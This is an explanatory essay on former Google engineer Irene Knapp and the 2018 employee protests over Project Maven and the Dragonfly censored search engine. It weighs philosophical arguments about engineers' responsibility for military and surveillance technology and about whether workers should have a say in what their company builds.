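# Irene Knapp on engineers' moral responsibility for military and surveillance AI

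## Who is Irene Knapp, and what were Google's workers protesting about?

Irene Knapp (they/them) is a software engineer who worked on privacy at Google from 2014 to 2019 and became one of the company's best-known employee activists. In speeches, interviews and a public letter they signed, Knapp has argued that people who build a system share responsibility for how armies and governments use it, and that workers may rightly act together as a check on what their employer builds. They have not argued for both claims in a single essay. The background to most of these statements is 2018, when Google's workers fought management over a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, a censored search engine for China, and the company's handling of sexual harassment.

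Knapp was a senior software engineer by the time they left Google, according to Business Insider. USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, says they worked on Google's advertising privacy team. Knapp co-wrote a petition for a safer workplace that gathered over 2,500 signatures. Business Insider credits it with new rules against harassment of employees and guidelines on what information staff could share on internal forums.

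After Google, Knapp moved to non-profit work. In 2024 they were Technology Director of Internet Safety Labs, a small organisation that tests software, especially school apps, for ways it could harm its users. They also have a role at Tech Inquiry, a non-profit created by Jack Poulson, a research scientist who resigned from Google over the China search engine. Knapp said on leaving Google that they would join forces with Poulson, and LittleSis, a database of ties between people and organisations, lists Knapp under Tech Inquiry's leadership and staff.

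Knapp chairs the Tech Worker Committee of the Coworker Solidarity Fund, which pays stipends to workers who organise. The committee advises on who should be eligible for money, according to the fund's team page, *Worker Funds*. LittleSis is slightly wrong in describing Knapp as chair of the fund itself, whose board president is Liz Fong-Jones, another former Google engineer. The committee and the fund both began in 2020, after a group of tech workers who had seen or suffered retaliation asked for a way to support each other.

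### What a privacy engineer does

Before Google launches a product, legal, privacy and security teams review it for problems, The Intercept reported in *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project*. For the China search engine, reviewers wanted to know whether hackers (including state hackers) could break in, whether users would control their own data, and whether people might unintentionally reveal something about themselves. Knapp told the podcast Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons (2024) that the job was to find the things about a product that could hurt people and make sure they don't.

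In the same interview, Knapp illustrated this reasoning with an example from early strategy discussions they took part in about what became Privacy Sandbox, Google's proposed replacement for the cookies that let advertisers follow people around the web. As Knapp describes the design, software on the user's own device sorts people into something like 10,000 groups, which advertisers can then target. Although this looks more private than tracking individuals, many minorities make up several per cent of the population, so any sorting fine enough to be useful for advertising is also fine enough to pick them out. If Google forbade sensitive categories such as religion, a machine-learning system set to maximise profit might still find a stand-in for them in what people buy. Knapp said we should assume this until someone shows a mechanism that prevents it, but did not claim to have measured it.

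Most engineers at a large company know little beyond their own product. Knapp called privacy work "horizontal", meaning that it touches everything the company makes. "It was my job to know all the company's damn secrets," they told the podcast. They also saw more of senior management than most staff did, and sometimes wrote answers that Google sent to regulators through a lawyer. Knapp said that a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, required Google to hire a privacy expert, and that the company hired several to avoid looking as if it was doing the minimum.

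Knapp first looked into labour law because of a dispute over diversity, not drones or China. In July 2017 James Damore, a Google engineer, posted an internal memo arguing that women were underrepresented in the industry for biological reasons, and that the company's diversity programmes were discriminatory. *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), a Fortune article based on interviews with 32 current and former employees, reports that after Google fired Damore, his sympathisers leaked comments by Fong-Jones and other diversity advocates to right-wing news sites, and harassment and violent threats followed. Knapp says the memo prompted them and their colleagues to read up on their rights for the first time. They learned that US law lets workers discuss their working conditions with each other and with the press.

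Knapp was still speaking about this in June 2018, when they presented a shareholder proposal on executive pay at the annual meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company. NDTV quoted them as saying, "The chilling effect of harassment and doxxing has impaired productivity and company culture." Doxxing means publishing someone's private details so that others can harass them. Fong-Jones was backing a petition on workplace harassment around the same time, according to *Google employees push to tie Alphabet executives’ pay to workplace diversity* (Los Angeles Times, 2018). This was probably the petition Knapp co-wrote.

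### Project Maven

Project Maven is a US Defense Department programme, begun in April 2017, that applies machine learning to military intelligence. It used computer vision, software trained to recognise what is in an image, to help analysts get through the Pentagon's backlog of drone footage. According to Tarnoff's *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, a sympathetic history of organising in the industry, Google signed a contract in September 2017 to work on the project.

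The software did not fire weapons, and Google's executives told worried employees that it was defensive rather than offensive. But software that finds things in drone footage can help someone choose what to strike, and many of the engineers feared that the military would use it to single out people for killing. Some also expected this contract to lead to bigger ones. Executives appealed to support for "our" military, but Kowitt notes that Google's workforce was spread around the world, and many employees had a different military or did not want to help any.

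Management kept the deal quiet. Several senior engineers objected through official channels, without result. Then Fong-Jones drew attention to the project in an internal post, according to workers quoted on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. Most employees first heard of Maven this way, in early 2018.

In February a letter began to circulate asking Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to cancel the project and warning of "military surveillance" and potentially lethal outcomes. It had about 3,100 signatures in the spring, according to *Google Employees’ Ire Over DoD’s AI Work Shows Need to Bridge Tech*, a Just Security essay by a former national security official. The official respected the protest but defended the programme, arguing that AI might correct analysts' mistakes and so reduce civilian casualties. The total eventually came close to 5,000, somewhat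 under 6 per cent of the 88,000 employees The Intercept reported Google had that year. That is a lot of people to sign a complaint against their own employer, but the count doesn't show what the other 94 per cent thought. Google maintained that the activists were a small, vocal group who did not speak for employees at large.

Besides collecting names, the organisers handed out stickers and made sure that someone asked about Maven at every weekly all-staff meeting. A few employees refused to interview job candidates. Management held three town halls on the ethics of AI to explain why it thought the work worthwhile. Organisers also kept count of the colleagues who resigned over the contract. One of them was Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland who was not working on drones herself, but whose work would have enabled later stages of Maven. She told Kowitt that Google was "building several steps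 toward killer drones flying around".

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles that included a promise not to build weapons.

Little is known about Knapp's part in the campaign. There is no known statement by them about Maven, and published accounts of the campaign do not name them among its organisers. The public record does not show whether they signed the letter. As a privacy engineer who saw many products, they may well have known about the contract early, but that is a guess based on the job description.

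### Project Dragonfly

Google ran a censored search engine in China from 2006 to 2010 and then withdrew, saying it could no longer tolerate the Chinese government's censorship and its hacking of activists' email accounts. In 2016 a few executives began to discuss going back. Engineers started on a prototype in early 2017, under the code name Dragonfly.

Dragonfly was a search app for phones that would have blacklisted thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights", "student protest" and "Nobel Prize". It would also have linked each person's searches to their mobile number and tracked their location. Executives planned to rely on a Chinese partner company whose data centres were likely to be in Beijing or Shanghai, within easy reach of the authorities. The objection to Dragonfly was therefore about surveillance as well as censorship, because a record of who had searched for pages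 about a protest, and from which phone, could get those people detained.

Yonatan Zunger, who had been an engineer at Google for 14 years, was responsible for writing the privacy review and made this point to the executives in charge. Zunger told The Intercept that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, wanted the review to be a formality. Zunger recalled that Beaumont, on hearing what the reviewers meant to check, replied, "I don't know if I want you asking those questions". Zunger's team still finished a report of more than a dozen pages. The team concluded that Google would have to function as part of the Chinese state's system of policing and surveillance, with little or no ability to resist its requests. Senior leaders then held the meeting at which Zunger had planned to present the findings, but nobody told Zunger or the security team about it. This is one side's account,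 though three other people who worked on Dragonfly corroborated what Zunger said about Beaumont's attitude to the review. Beaumont did not respond to The Intercept, and Google declined to answer its questions.

Only a few hundred employees knew about Dragonfly, and managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with anyone outside the project. Some people who worked on parts of it did not know what the parts were for. Only six to eight privacy and security staff worked on it. Knapp's remark about knowing all the company's secrets therefore needs qualifying, because management could keep a product from nearly everyone whose job was to examine such products.

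Most of Google's staff learned of Dragonfly from the press when The Intercept revealed it in August 2018, two months after the Maven announcement. Pichai later called it an experiment and said nothing was imminent. This confused staff on the project, who had been told to have it ready for launch between January and April 2019, or sooner. Employees were divided, and some supported a return to China. Poulson says he was the sixth or seventh person to give Dragonfly as a reason for resigning.

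Knapp was one of the employees who signed the public letter of 27 November 2018 asking Google to drop the project. Business Insider reported that when Knapp left the company the next year, they cited secretive projects like this one as part of the reason they no longer believed Google's support for employee-led action was "heartfelt". No published account places Knapp on Zunger's review team.

### The walkout

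The walkout of 1 November 2018 was about sexual harassment, not military AI, so joining it doesn't show that someone opposed Maven or Dragonfly.

A week earlier, the New York Times had reported that Google gave Andy Rubin, the executive who created the Android phone software, a $90 million exit package even though it had found a sexual misconduct accusation against him credible. Rubin said the story contained numerous inaccuracies about his employment. About 20,000 workers in 50 cities left their desks, starting in Tokyo at 11:10 a.m., roughly four times as many as had signed the Maven letter. The protesters included contractors, who made up more than half of Google's workforce and ran a greater risk of retaliation if they reported harassment.

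The organisers wanted an end to forced arbitration, the rule that employees must settle disputes with the company in private proceedings instead of in court. This change would help people who had already suffered harassment, and Kowitt reports that it was the only demand Google met. The organisers also asked for a workers' representative on the board, which would give employees some voice in all the company's decisions, including those about contracts. Google refused, and for Fong-Jones that was the biggest disappointment of the affair.

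Some people were involved in more than one of the protests. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research group, helped organise the walkout and had been active against Maven and Dragonfly. Asked why tech workers were protesting, she talked about responsibility for the product as much as treatment at work. She told Kowitt that people were starting to say "I don't want to be complicit in this", and that she did not see "many other structures in place right now that are checking tech power".

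In their joint statements, which Tarnoff quotes, the organisers connected the walkout to the Maven campaign more loosely. In their press release they described the walkout as part of a "growing movement", but the other members they named were teachers and fast food workers, not opponents of drones. "We have to take action together," they wrote, meaning employees and contractors. They shared the Maven campaign's method of collective action and its idea of their position in the company. One of the main Maven organisers had told Tarnoff that the campaign taught people that however good their jobs were, "they're still workers, not owners". Five months later, the crowds at the walkout chanted about workers' rights.

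Kowitt adds that the disputes had secrecy in common, which seems right. Management had kept the drone contract, the search engine and the payment to Rubin secret, and employees found out about each from a colleague's post or a newspaper. Employees who don't know what their labour is for can't make their own informed ethical decisions about giving it to the company, which Colin McMillen, an engineer who left Google in early 2019, said they should be able to do.

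Business Insider names Whittaker and Claire Stapleton as organisers of the walkout. It credits Knapp with other work, chiefly the safe-workplace petition and the speeches to shareholders. There is no record of whether Knapp walked out that day, though they had campaigned publicly against the harassment of employees since at least that June.

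## What does Knapp say engineers are responsible for, and does the argument hold?

Knapp joined the walkout and has spoken publicly about Project Maven. In *Google Workers Rise Up* (2019), an episode of Bloomberg's podcast Decrypted, they describe coming down from a remote part of the campus with a protest sign. The presenters say that Knapp, like most of the staff, learned of the drone contract only when the press reported it in March 2018, so Knapp's work in privacy had apparently given them no early warning.

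Knapp said that most people who hear about Maven think of bombs, but that Knapp, as an engineer, thought of surveillance, because the United States has drones that can watch a whole city at once. Knapp did not think any government deserved that much power, and added that if they had wanted to work for a defence contractor, they would have joined one. The objection to surveillance would apply at any company, but the remark about contractors concerns what Google's staff had signed up for, so it gives an engineer at an arms manufacturer no reason to object.

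### The Dragonfly letter

The public letter of 27 November 2018 mixes the same two complaints. Its signatories, who call themselves simply Google employees, join Amnesty International in asking the company to cancel the Chinese search engine. They point out that Chinese law would require Google to give the state ready access to users' data, and that such monitoring was already harming Uyghurs, women's rights advocates and students. They expect censored results to help the government spread disinformation and silence dissent. They also warn that making these concessions to China would make it harder for Google to refuse them to other countries.

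The employees write that they oppose "technologies that aid the powerful in oppressing the vulnerable" in any country, and that their objection is not about China. This is the closest they come to stating a general principle. They also say that many of them joined Google because of its values, including its earlier stand on Chinese censorship, and they list Maven among the year's disappointments. Knapp therefore signed a criticism of both Maven and Dragonfly.

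According to The Intercept's *Hundreds of Google Employees Tell Bosses to Cancel Censored Search* (2018), 11 employees published the letter in the morning and more than 240 had signed by the evening. The total reached 445 the next day, including two directors, 36 managers and 70 senior engineers. The list includes "Irene Knapp, Software Engineer". The 445 signatories were about half a per cent of the workforce and roughly a tenth of the number who signed against Maven, but they signed publicly. The organisers had tried since August to keep the dispute inside the company, and went public largely because executives would not answer their questions.

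In the letter, the employees write that giving the Chinese government access to user data "would make Google complicit in oppression and human rights abuses". They never call the engineers complicit. For themselves, they claim a right: "We deserve to know what we're building and we deserve a say". The letter against Maven, which Knapp may or may not have signed, comes closer to asserting a duty: "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*). Even there, "we" could mean the workers or Google.

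### How a moral choice gets lost

Knapp has said more about individual engineers in their own interviews. On Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons in 2024, they said that people inside a company come to treat management's orders as laws of nature rather than as decisions made by other people. An order often arrives from several levels up as a yes or no, without reasons, so the engineer begins to ask what is still possible within the constraint. After a while the engineer assumes that somebody had a good reason for the order and starts to justify it. Knapp used to warn their teammates about this and still found it hard to correct for.

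Knapp also said that Google got away with things because managers broke each moral decision into so many small choices that the people making them lost their sense of right and wrong in the paperwork. Dragonfly illustrates this, though Knapp does not use it as an example. One engineer adds a list of blocked phrases, another adds a login by phone number, and a third connects the system to a partner's data centre. Each task is ordinary, and no engineer is explicitly asked to help the police find dissidents.

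Knapp thinks the managers did this deliberately. Knapp was similarly blunt in a farewell post published in September 2019, writing that "When Google apologizes for things, they're sorry they got caught", as Business Insider reported. But Knapp left on bad terms and is describing other people's motives, and any team has to divide a large software project into small tasks. The argument does not depend on the accusation, because engineers can lose sight of what they are building whether or not anyone wants them to.

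On the podcast, Knapp also said that if you are trying to change society, then society is a stakeholder. Knapp said the industry had believed it would improve the world through technology whether people liked it or not, and admitted that they had once accepted this outlook too uncritically. The point matters a lot for engineers who build surveillance tools, because people filmed by a drone can't opt out the way a customer can decline to use a product.

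Knapp's example of engineers acting responsibly is a contact-tracing system that Apple and Google worked on together early in the Covid pandemic. Some of Knapp's friends helped design the system, which notified people who had been near someone infected. As Knapp explains the design, neither the server nor the people you met could learn about the encounter until a mathematical operation found a match. The engineers feared that governments would otherwise build something that recorded everyone's movements. Knapp said that senior managers took the credit, and that the project could not have happened unless the engineers had seen it as a moral duty. But Knapp had already left Google and did not know who started the project, so the claim about duty is partly inferred from knowing the people involved.

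### The argument in steps

Neither Knapp nor the letter sets these thoughts out as a single argument. Put together, they come to something like this:

1. Companies should not build technologies that help the powerful to oppress the vulnerable. This is the letter's principle.
2. A company that supplies such a technology is complicit in the oppression, even if a government carries it out. The letter makes this claim about Google and Dragonfly; the general form is supplied here.
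3. The people a technology affects have a stake in how it works, whether or not they are customers. This is Knapp's.
4. Management's orders are human decisions, and splitting a decision into small tasks does not stop it from being a moral one. Knapp states the first half, and their complaint about paperwork assumes the second.
5. Someone who knowingly does part of the work shares responsibility for the result, however small the part. This premise is supplied.
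6. So engineers share responsibility for the oppressive uses of what they knowingly help to build, and should not help to build it.

The letter's principle is vague about what counts as "aid". A database or a good camera can help a government to oppress people, so the word must mean more than "be useful to". Dragonfly is an easy case because surveillance and censorship were conditions of launching it. Maven is harder because its defenders argued that better image analysis could save civilians, and someone who believes that will deny that the project was oppressive. Knapp would presumably reply that no government should have the power to watch whole cities, but engineers are no better placed than other people to make that political judgement.

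The argument depends mostly on the supplied premise about sharing responsibility, though. Without it, a company could be guilty of something terrible while everyone who worked there was innocent. Knapp does not cite the philosophers who have written about this, but their arguments are directly relevant.

### Too many hands

When hundreds of people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to say that any of them is responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), which was about government. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in a 1996 essay. She also listed three other barriers to accountability: the habit of dismissing bugs as unavoidable, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies' freedom to own software without being liable for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues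 (2022), who include Nissenbaum, revisit the essay in light of machine learning.

On the usual account, a person is responsible for an outcome if their actions or omissions helped to cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, argues that this test works better in organisations than people expect, provided that we describe the outcome specifically enough. Perhaps no individual caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but we may well find somebody who failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well.

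The same method works for Dragonfly. No engineer at Google would have caused the arrest of a particular student in Beijing alone, because the arrest would also have required a policeman, a law and a partner company. But someone would have written the code that linked searches to phone numbers, and that person would be responsible for the link and its predictable consequences.

Thompson also explains why blaming the company is not enough. If only the organisation is responsible, either all its members are equally to blame or all are excused, whatever each of them did. That seems clearly wrong when one employee designed the blocklist and another ran the canteen.

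Thompson acknowledges that this method has a limit, because the harm a large organisation does can exceed the sum of what we could reasonably blame its members for. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider such talk of shortfalls "too quick" and attribute it mainly to a mistake of method. Even if Thompson is right, the shortfall only affects the total amount of blame and does not excuse the engineer who wrote a particular piece of code.

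In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz defends shared responsibility without relying on what each person causes. One bomber crew in an enormous raid may make no difference to whether the city burns, but Kutz holds its members accountable because they intentionally took part in the raid. His argument would support the premise that even a small part counts, at least for engineers who knew what Dragonfly was. It gives much less support for blaming those who didn't know.

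Compulsion might excuse some of the others. Knapp said on the podcast that privacy workers do not lack moral will, but that the company will fire them if they push too hard. The threat of losing a well-paid job should soften our judgement of people who kept quiet, but it does not remove their responsibility, at least if they could find another job without much trouble.

### If I don't, someone else will

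If an engineer refuses work and Google gives it to a colleague, it is not obvious what the refusal has achieved. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known treatment of this problem, in which he imagined a chemist called George.

George has just finished a doctorate and can't find work. He has poor health and small children, and his wife has to work, which strains the family. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George says he opposes chemical warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will still exist if George refuses, and that the job will go to someone without George's scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

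If only the consequences matter, the older man seems to be right, because George's taking the job would make his family better off and slightly slow the development of chemical weapons. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they do overall, should tell George to accept and should find the answer obvious. In *Against Utilitarianism*, Williams doubts that it could be the right answer at all. He thinks utilitarianism leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do.

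The argument that someone else would have built it rests on a utilitarian assumption that Bernard Williams called negative responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, this assumption makes me as responsible for what I allow or fail to prevent as for what I do. Williams defended the opposite view with the example of a driver who runs over a child through no fault of their own. We would think it obtuse to tell the driver not to feel bad. On Williams's view, what we have done belongs to us in a way that what we have merely witnessed does not. If that is right, engineers remain responsible for what they build even if someone else would have built it.

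But the driver example appeals to feelings, which a utilitarian will discount. Williams anticipated the charge that refusing to get one's hands dirty is self-indulgent squeamishness, and the charge has some force. If the police detain a student because of a search record, the student gains nothing from a particular engineer's refusal to write the code.

A second reply applies better to Google than to George. Williams considers whether George's refusal might set an example to others, but dismisses the idea because George's situation is not public enough and other chemists have probably made up their minds. The Dragonfly signatories, by contrast, refused publicly and together, at a company that needed many skilled people to finish the product. Replacing several hundred engineers takes far more time and money than replacing one, and the remaining staff may start to ask questions.

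That reply depends on what happened to Maven after the protests. Knapp told Decrypted they had a strong feeling that the military had turned to a startup, which was still running Maven on Google's publicly available services, but offered no evidence. The Intercept (2019) did report that a new vendor had taken over and that Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Knapp therefore believed that a successful refusal might not have stopped the work, but still told the interviewer, when asked, that the protests had absolutely been worth it.

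Knapp's contact-tracing example complicates the argument further, because the engineers built that system thinking someone else would otherwise build a worse one, which is very close to the older chemist's reasoning. An advocate of Dragonfly could say the same about leaving Chinese users to local search engines. Knapp can't consistently praise this reasoning in one case and rule it out in the other. The better distinction is that the contact-tracing engineers made a product that protected people from surveillance, whereas George would be helping to make the weapon he opposes, even if more slowly. The fact that someone else would do the work can be a good reason to build a safer product, but it is a much weaker reason to help build a harmful one.

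### Not knowing what the code is for

The argument covers only people who knowingly help, and many engineers do not know they are helping. Knapp learned about Dragonfly from the press. Some engineers write general-purpose software, such as a storage system or an image classifier, that anyone with a credit card can rent.

Thompson argues that ignorance excuses less than people hope. An executive can be at fault without having foreseen that a particular drilling team would skip a particular procedure, because certain patterns of fault are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take precautions. Similarly, an engineer need not foresee a particular air strike to realise that an army may use image recognition to choose targets.

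But Thompson was writing about officials and executives, who can usually find out what is going on. The standard fits a director or a privacy reviewer better than a junior engineer whose managers have hidden the project. The letter's demand to know "what we're building" therefore matters to the argument. If a company keeps its engineers ignorant, much of the responsibility moves to the people who chose to withhold the information.

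Knapp had a stricter rule for advertising software, which was to assume that it singles out minorities until someone shows what prevents it. Knapp did not extend this rule to armies. If we do, an engineer whose employer sells a capable surveillance tool to a customer with a motive to misuse it should assume misuse until somebody can point to a safeguard. That seems reasonable for a tool made to order, but applying the rule to everything an army might find useful would forbid even general-purpose software such as spreadsheets.

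General-purpose AI falls between these cases. Fortune (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, who wrote of the company's deal with the Pentagon that "Google affirms it can't veto usage". If Turner is right, the engineers who train the model can't know how the military will use it, and they can't rely on Google to intervene. But they do know that Google has given up its veto, so they are aware of the risk.

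### Refusing and organising

Laura Nolan, the engineer in Ireland who resigned over Maven, had an unusually clear choice because a colleague told her what the work was for. In an interview with the Internet Health Report (2022), Nolan recalls leading a team responsible for part of Google's cloud infrastructure. In late 2017, a technical lead in San Francisco told her that the team would have to help build air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks, so that Google could process classified information. When Nolan asked why the company would take on something so complex and expensive, she learned that it was for Project Maven.

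Building the data centres was several steps removed from the drones. It is among the most general-purpose work in engineering, and most people who build a data centre bear no responsibility for what its customers do. But Nolan now knew why Google wanted these data centres. She raised her objections with almost every senior person she could reach, and eventually left. She told the interviewer that no individual can stop a large corporation, but "I have the power to walk away and not contribute to it".

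That describes a duty not to take part, which one person can fulfil alone, even if the project goes ahead. A duty to organise is more demanding, since it means persuading colleagues, staying in a job one may have come to dislike, and accepting some responsibility for whether the project goes ahead. Nolan credited Meredith Whittaker with much of the organising against Maven. As well as walking away herself, Whittaker later spoke to the press and campaigned at the United Nations for limits on autonomous weapons.

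Knapp leaned towards organising. They stayed at Google for more than a year after the Maven dispute, and in their farewell post they wrote "This is a relay race" and counted the communities they had built there as their greatest achievements. But organising can fail even when it is done well. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a former researcher at the laboratory describes spending months asking people, including senior figures known for their concern about AI ethics, to help keep its commitment against supporting killer robots, but nearly all of them declined.

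The six-step argument supports Nolan's refusal more directly than it supports Knapp's organising. If you share responsibility for what you knowingly help to build, you can avoid that responsibility by stopping. Showing that you must also organise requires a further premise, that people who can help to prevent a serious harm with a bearable sacrifice ought to try. Many people would accept that premise, but it applies to anyone with influence over the company, not only to engineers. What counts as bearable will also differ between a senior engineer with savings and someone in George's position. The replaceability objection is, if anything, a reason to accept the premise. If one engineer's refusal changes nothing because a colleague will take over, an engineer who wants to stop the work has to talk to the colleague.

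## Should workers have a say in what a company builds for armies and states?

Engineers who talk to their colleagues can turn one person's refusal into pressure on the whole company, but whether they should have that influence is a separate question. Knapp argues that they should, mainly because of what workers know. At a rally outside Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2019, Knapp told a reporter that Google needed to listen to employees from marginalised backgrounds, "many of whom could have warned it about many of the major disasters" it had faced. Knapp added that some had tried and the company hadn't listened. Knapp also told the crowd that staff would not have had to demonstrate if Google had consulted them at the outset, according to Roll Call's *Google workers, labor advocates confront parent Alphabet over practices*.

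Knapp returned to the idea in 2024 on Firewalls Don't Stop Dragons, calling marginalised experience "a job qualification" for privacy work because people who have lived with a danger think of it when others don't.

Knapp did not name the disasters in the comment to the reporter, but Dragonfly fits. A few days after the press revealed the project, a Beijing-born employee who had worked for Google in China in 2006 posted a warning on an internal forum. He called colleagues naive if they thought Google could fight censorship by being in the country, and he suspected the motives of any Chinese company willing to partner with it. BuzzFeed News' *Google Employees Are Organizing To Protest The Company’s Secret, Censored Search Engine* reported the post. He could have told management this before anyone wrote code.

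It is less clear that management would have acted on it. Yonatan Zunger's privacy team warned about Dragonfly in advance, but the executives in charge bypassed the review. Workers gain little from knowing about a danger unless someone has to listen to them.

### The letter of August 2018

About 1,400 Google employees signed a letter about that problem in August 2018. In the accompanying email, two of them wrote that "Individual employees organizing against the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard". They called this approach "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and pointed out that it only works if employees know about a project.

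The signatories wanted management to declare a Code Yellow, Google's standard procedure for an urgent problem that affects several teams, in which an executive takes responsibility and everyone involved gets at least weekly updates. They asked for:

- an ethics review structure that included representatives of rank-and-file employees;
- ombudspeople, meaning officials who look into complaints, whom employees would help to select;
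- enough openness about projects for each employee to make an ethical choice about what to work on;
- published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and "Airgap GCP", apparently the air-gapped cloud work that Laura Nolan had objected to, and regular reports on new areas of concern.

Openness would help individual engineers, who can't refuse to work on something unless they know what it is. The review structure is more ambitious because it would give staff a collective say. But the employees did not ask for a veto, or explain how their colleagues would choose the representatives or what would happen if the representatives disagreed with executives. BuzzFeed News published the letter without the signatories' names, so it is unclear whether Knapp signed it.

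Meyer (2018) pointed out in *Google Employees Outraged Over Its Chinese Search Engine* that Google's staff had signed a code of conduct telling them to "speak up" about anything they thought wasn't right. This invited objections but did not commit the company to acting on them.

### Two shareholder meetings

Knapp tried a more formal route at Alphabet's annual meetings in 2018 and 2019, though neither of their proposals was about military AI. In June 2018 they spoke for Zevin Asset Management, a Boston investment firm. Its proposal, *Integrating Sustainability & Diversity Metrics into Executive Compensation* (2018), called only for a report from a board committee on whether it was feasible to tie the chief executive's incentive pay to sustainability, including diversity among senior executives.

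Knapp's speech was mostly about diversity. They told the meeting that employees who worked on diversity had met with "a disorganised array of responses, including formal reprimand", according to Sharma and Dave's *Alphabet shareholders vote down diversity goals* (2018). The Los Angeles Times reported that Alphabet replied that the proposal would add nothing to its existing commitments, and noted that Larry Page, its co-founder and then chief executive, drew a salary of $1 a year. The point about Page was fair, and the 2019 version, reproduced in Trillium's *Alphabet, Inc* (2019), largely addressed it by covering senior executives in general.

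The proposal got 57.9 million votes for and 605.5 million against in 2018, just under 9 per cent support, according to Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2018). The Associated Press (2018) reported that Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin controlled 51 per cent of the voting power through shares that carry ten votes each. Together, they could therefore defeat any proposal.

But the founders' control only partly explains the defeat. If they cast all their votes against Knapp, they account for at least 358 million of the total, and roughly four-fifths of the remaining votes also went against the proposal. By the same calculation, a separate proposal for one vote per share received a clear majority of the other votes. Many investors wanted more power over the founders, but Knapp and Zevin had not persuaded most of them about executive pay.

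In 2019 Alphabet's management opposed all 13 shareholder proposals, including Knapp's, and all of them failed. A colleague of Knapp's presented one about Dragonfly. Azzad, an investment firm that describes itself as socially responsible, had sent the proposal to the company in December 2018 (Azzad Asset Management, 2018). The investors wanted Alphabet to publish an assessment of how censored search in China could affect human rights.

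Open MIC's *Employees and Shareholders Join Forces at Alphabet Annual Meeting* (2019) includes a statement that an anonymous employee wrote for the presenter to read. The employee, who grew up in China as an illegal second child under the one-child policy, described a "fear that my work becomes a weapon wielded in the oppression of people". They asked the board to treat Dragonfly as engineers treat a failure, by working out what went wrong, asking co-workers to review it and writing instructions for next time. This request is close to Knapp's argument that people with relevant experience should be involved early, but unlike Knapp's own proposals, it concerns a surveillance product.

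Shareholder votes remain a poor tool for workers. Alphabet pays its staff in a class of shares with no votes, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), so employees can own a lot of its stock and still have no say in how it is run. By June 2026 Page and Brin held 52.7 per cent of the votes, and all ten shareholder proposals failed. One of them, filed by Zevin Asset Management (2026), concerned oversight of the data that Google processes, including for its cloud customers, and got 6 per cent of the vote.

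### Who should decide about defence

In October 2018, a few months after Google said it would leave Maven, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, warned that if big technology companies turned their backs on the Defense Department, "this country is going to be in trouble". Huang reported the remark for the South China Morning Post. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, made a more careful case the same month in a post that Microsoft supplied as its response to questions about military work. He said the people who defend the United States should have the best technology. He accepted that AI raised new ethical questions about weapons, and wanted to address them through the country's "civic and democratic processes".

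There is a serious democratic argument against giving workers a say. Voters choose a government, which decides how to defend the country and can lose the next election if it decides badly. A few thousand engineers have skills the armed forces may struggle to find elsewhere. If those engineers all refuse to help, they in effect veto a policy that voters could have changed but didn't. People who sympathise with the Maven protest might object if engineers refused, just as sincerely, to build software for collecting taxes.

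However, a government's right to decide what to buy does not include a right to decide who must sell it. Google was legally free to bid for Maven or not, and its unelected executives made that choice in private. The workers were therefore disputing the company's decision, not one made by Congress. Smith partly accepts this, since he said that Microsoft did not expect all its staff to agree and that they could ask for a different project. The reply would be weaker if Google had been the only possible supplier, but it wasn't. Deference to elected governments also cannot justify Dragonfly, because a one-party state would have set its terms.

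By 2026, Google's contract with the Pentagon reflected a view similar to Bezos and Smith's. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, a Chinese-language account of a BBC investigation, reports that the military may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. The contract rules out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that Google was one of eight companies in the agreements on classified networks that the US government announced on 1 May.

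Leaving the limits to the law is reasonable only if the law is clear about the difficult cases. In 2019, US policy already required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but KQED's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* notes that many people found this standard murky. The contract also relies on the word "appropriate".

### Whom the staff speak for

The median Alphabet employee earned $310,826 in 2025. Peter Thiel, who co-founded the defence contractor Palantir, complained in a 2019 op-ed quoted by Gizmodo that Silicon Valley was isolated "from the problems of other places". It is not obvious why such well-paid people should have extra influence over a country's wars.

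Workers may not speak for each other either. McGirt (2018) reported in *Google Employees Demand Action On Diversity* that Justin Danhof, of a conservative think tank, told the 2018 meeting that conservative thinking appeared to be "verboten" at Google. If Danhof was right, colleagues who favoured working with the Pentagon may have kept quiet, and the petitions made opinion look more one-sided than it was. At Clarifai, a smaller AI company that also worked on Maven, KQED found that plenty of staff were comfortable with the project.

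If 1,400 employees sign a petition, it only has to represent those 1,400. But an employee representative on an ethics review speaks for colleagues who may disagree, so Danhof's complaint is a serious one there. The obvious answer is an election in which supporters of military work can vote too, but the August letter does not mention one.

Google's executives were even less representative of the public. Pichai reportedly earned $302 million over three years, and Zevin counted four women and one person of colour from an underrepresented group among the company's top 31 executives in 2016.

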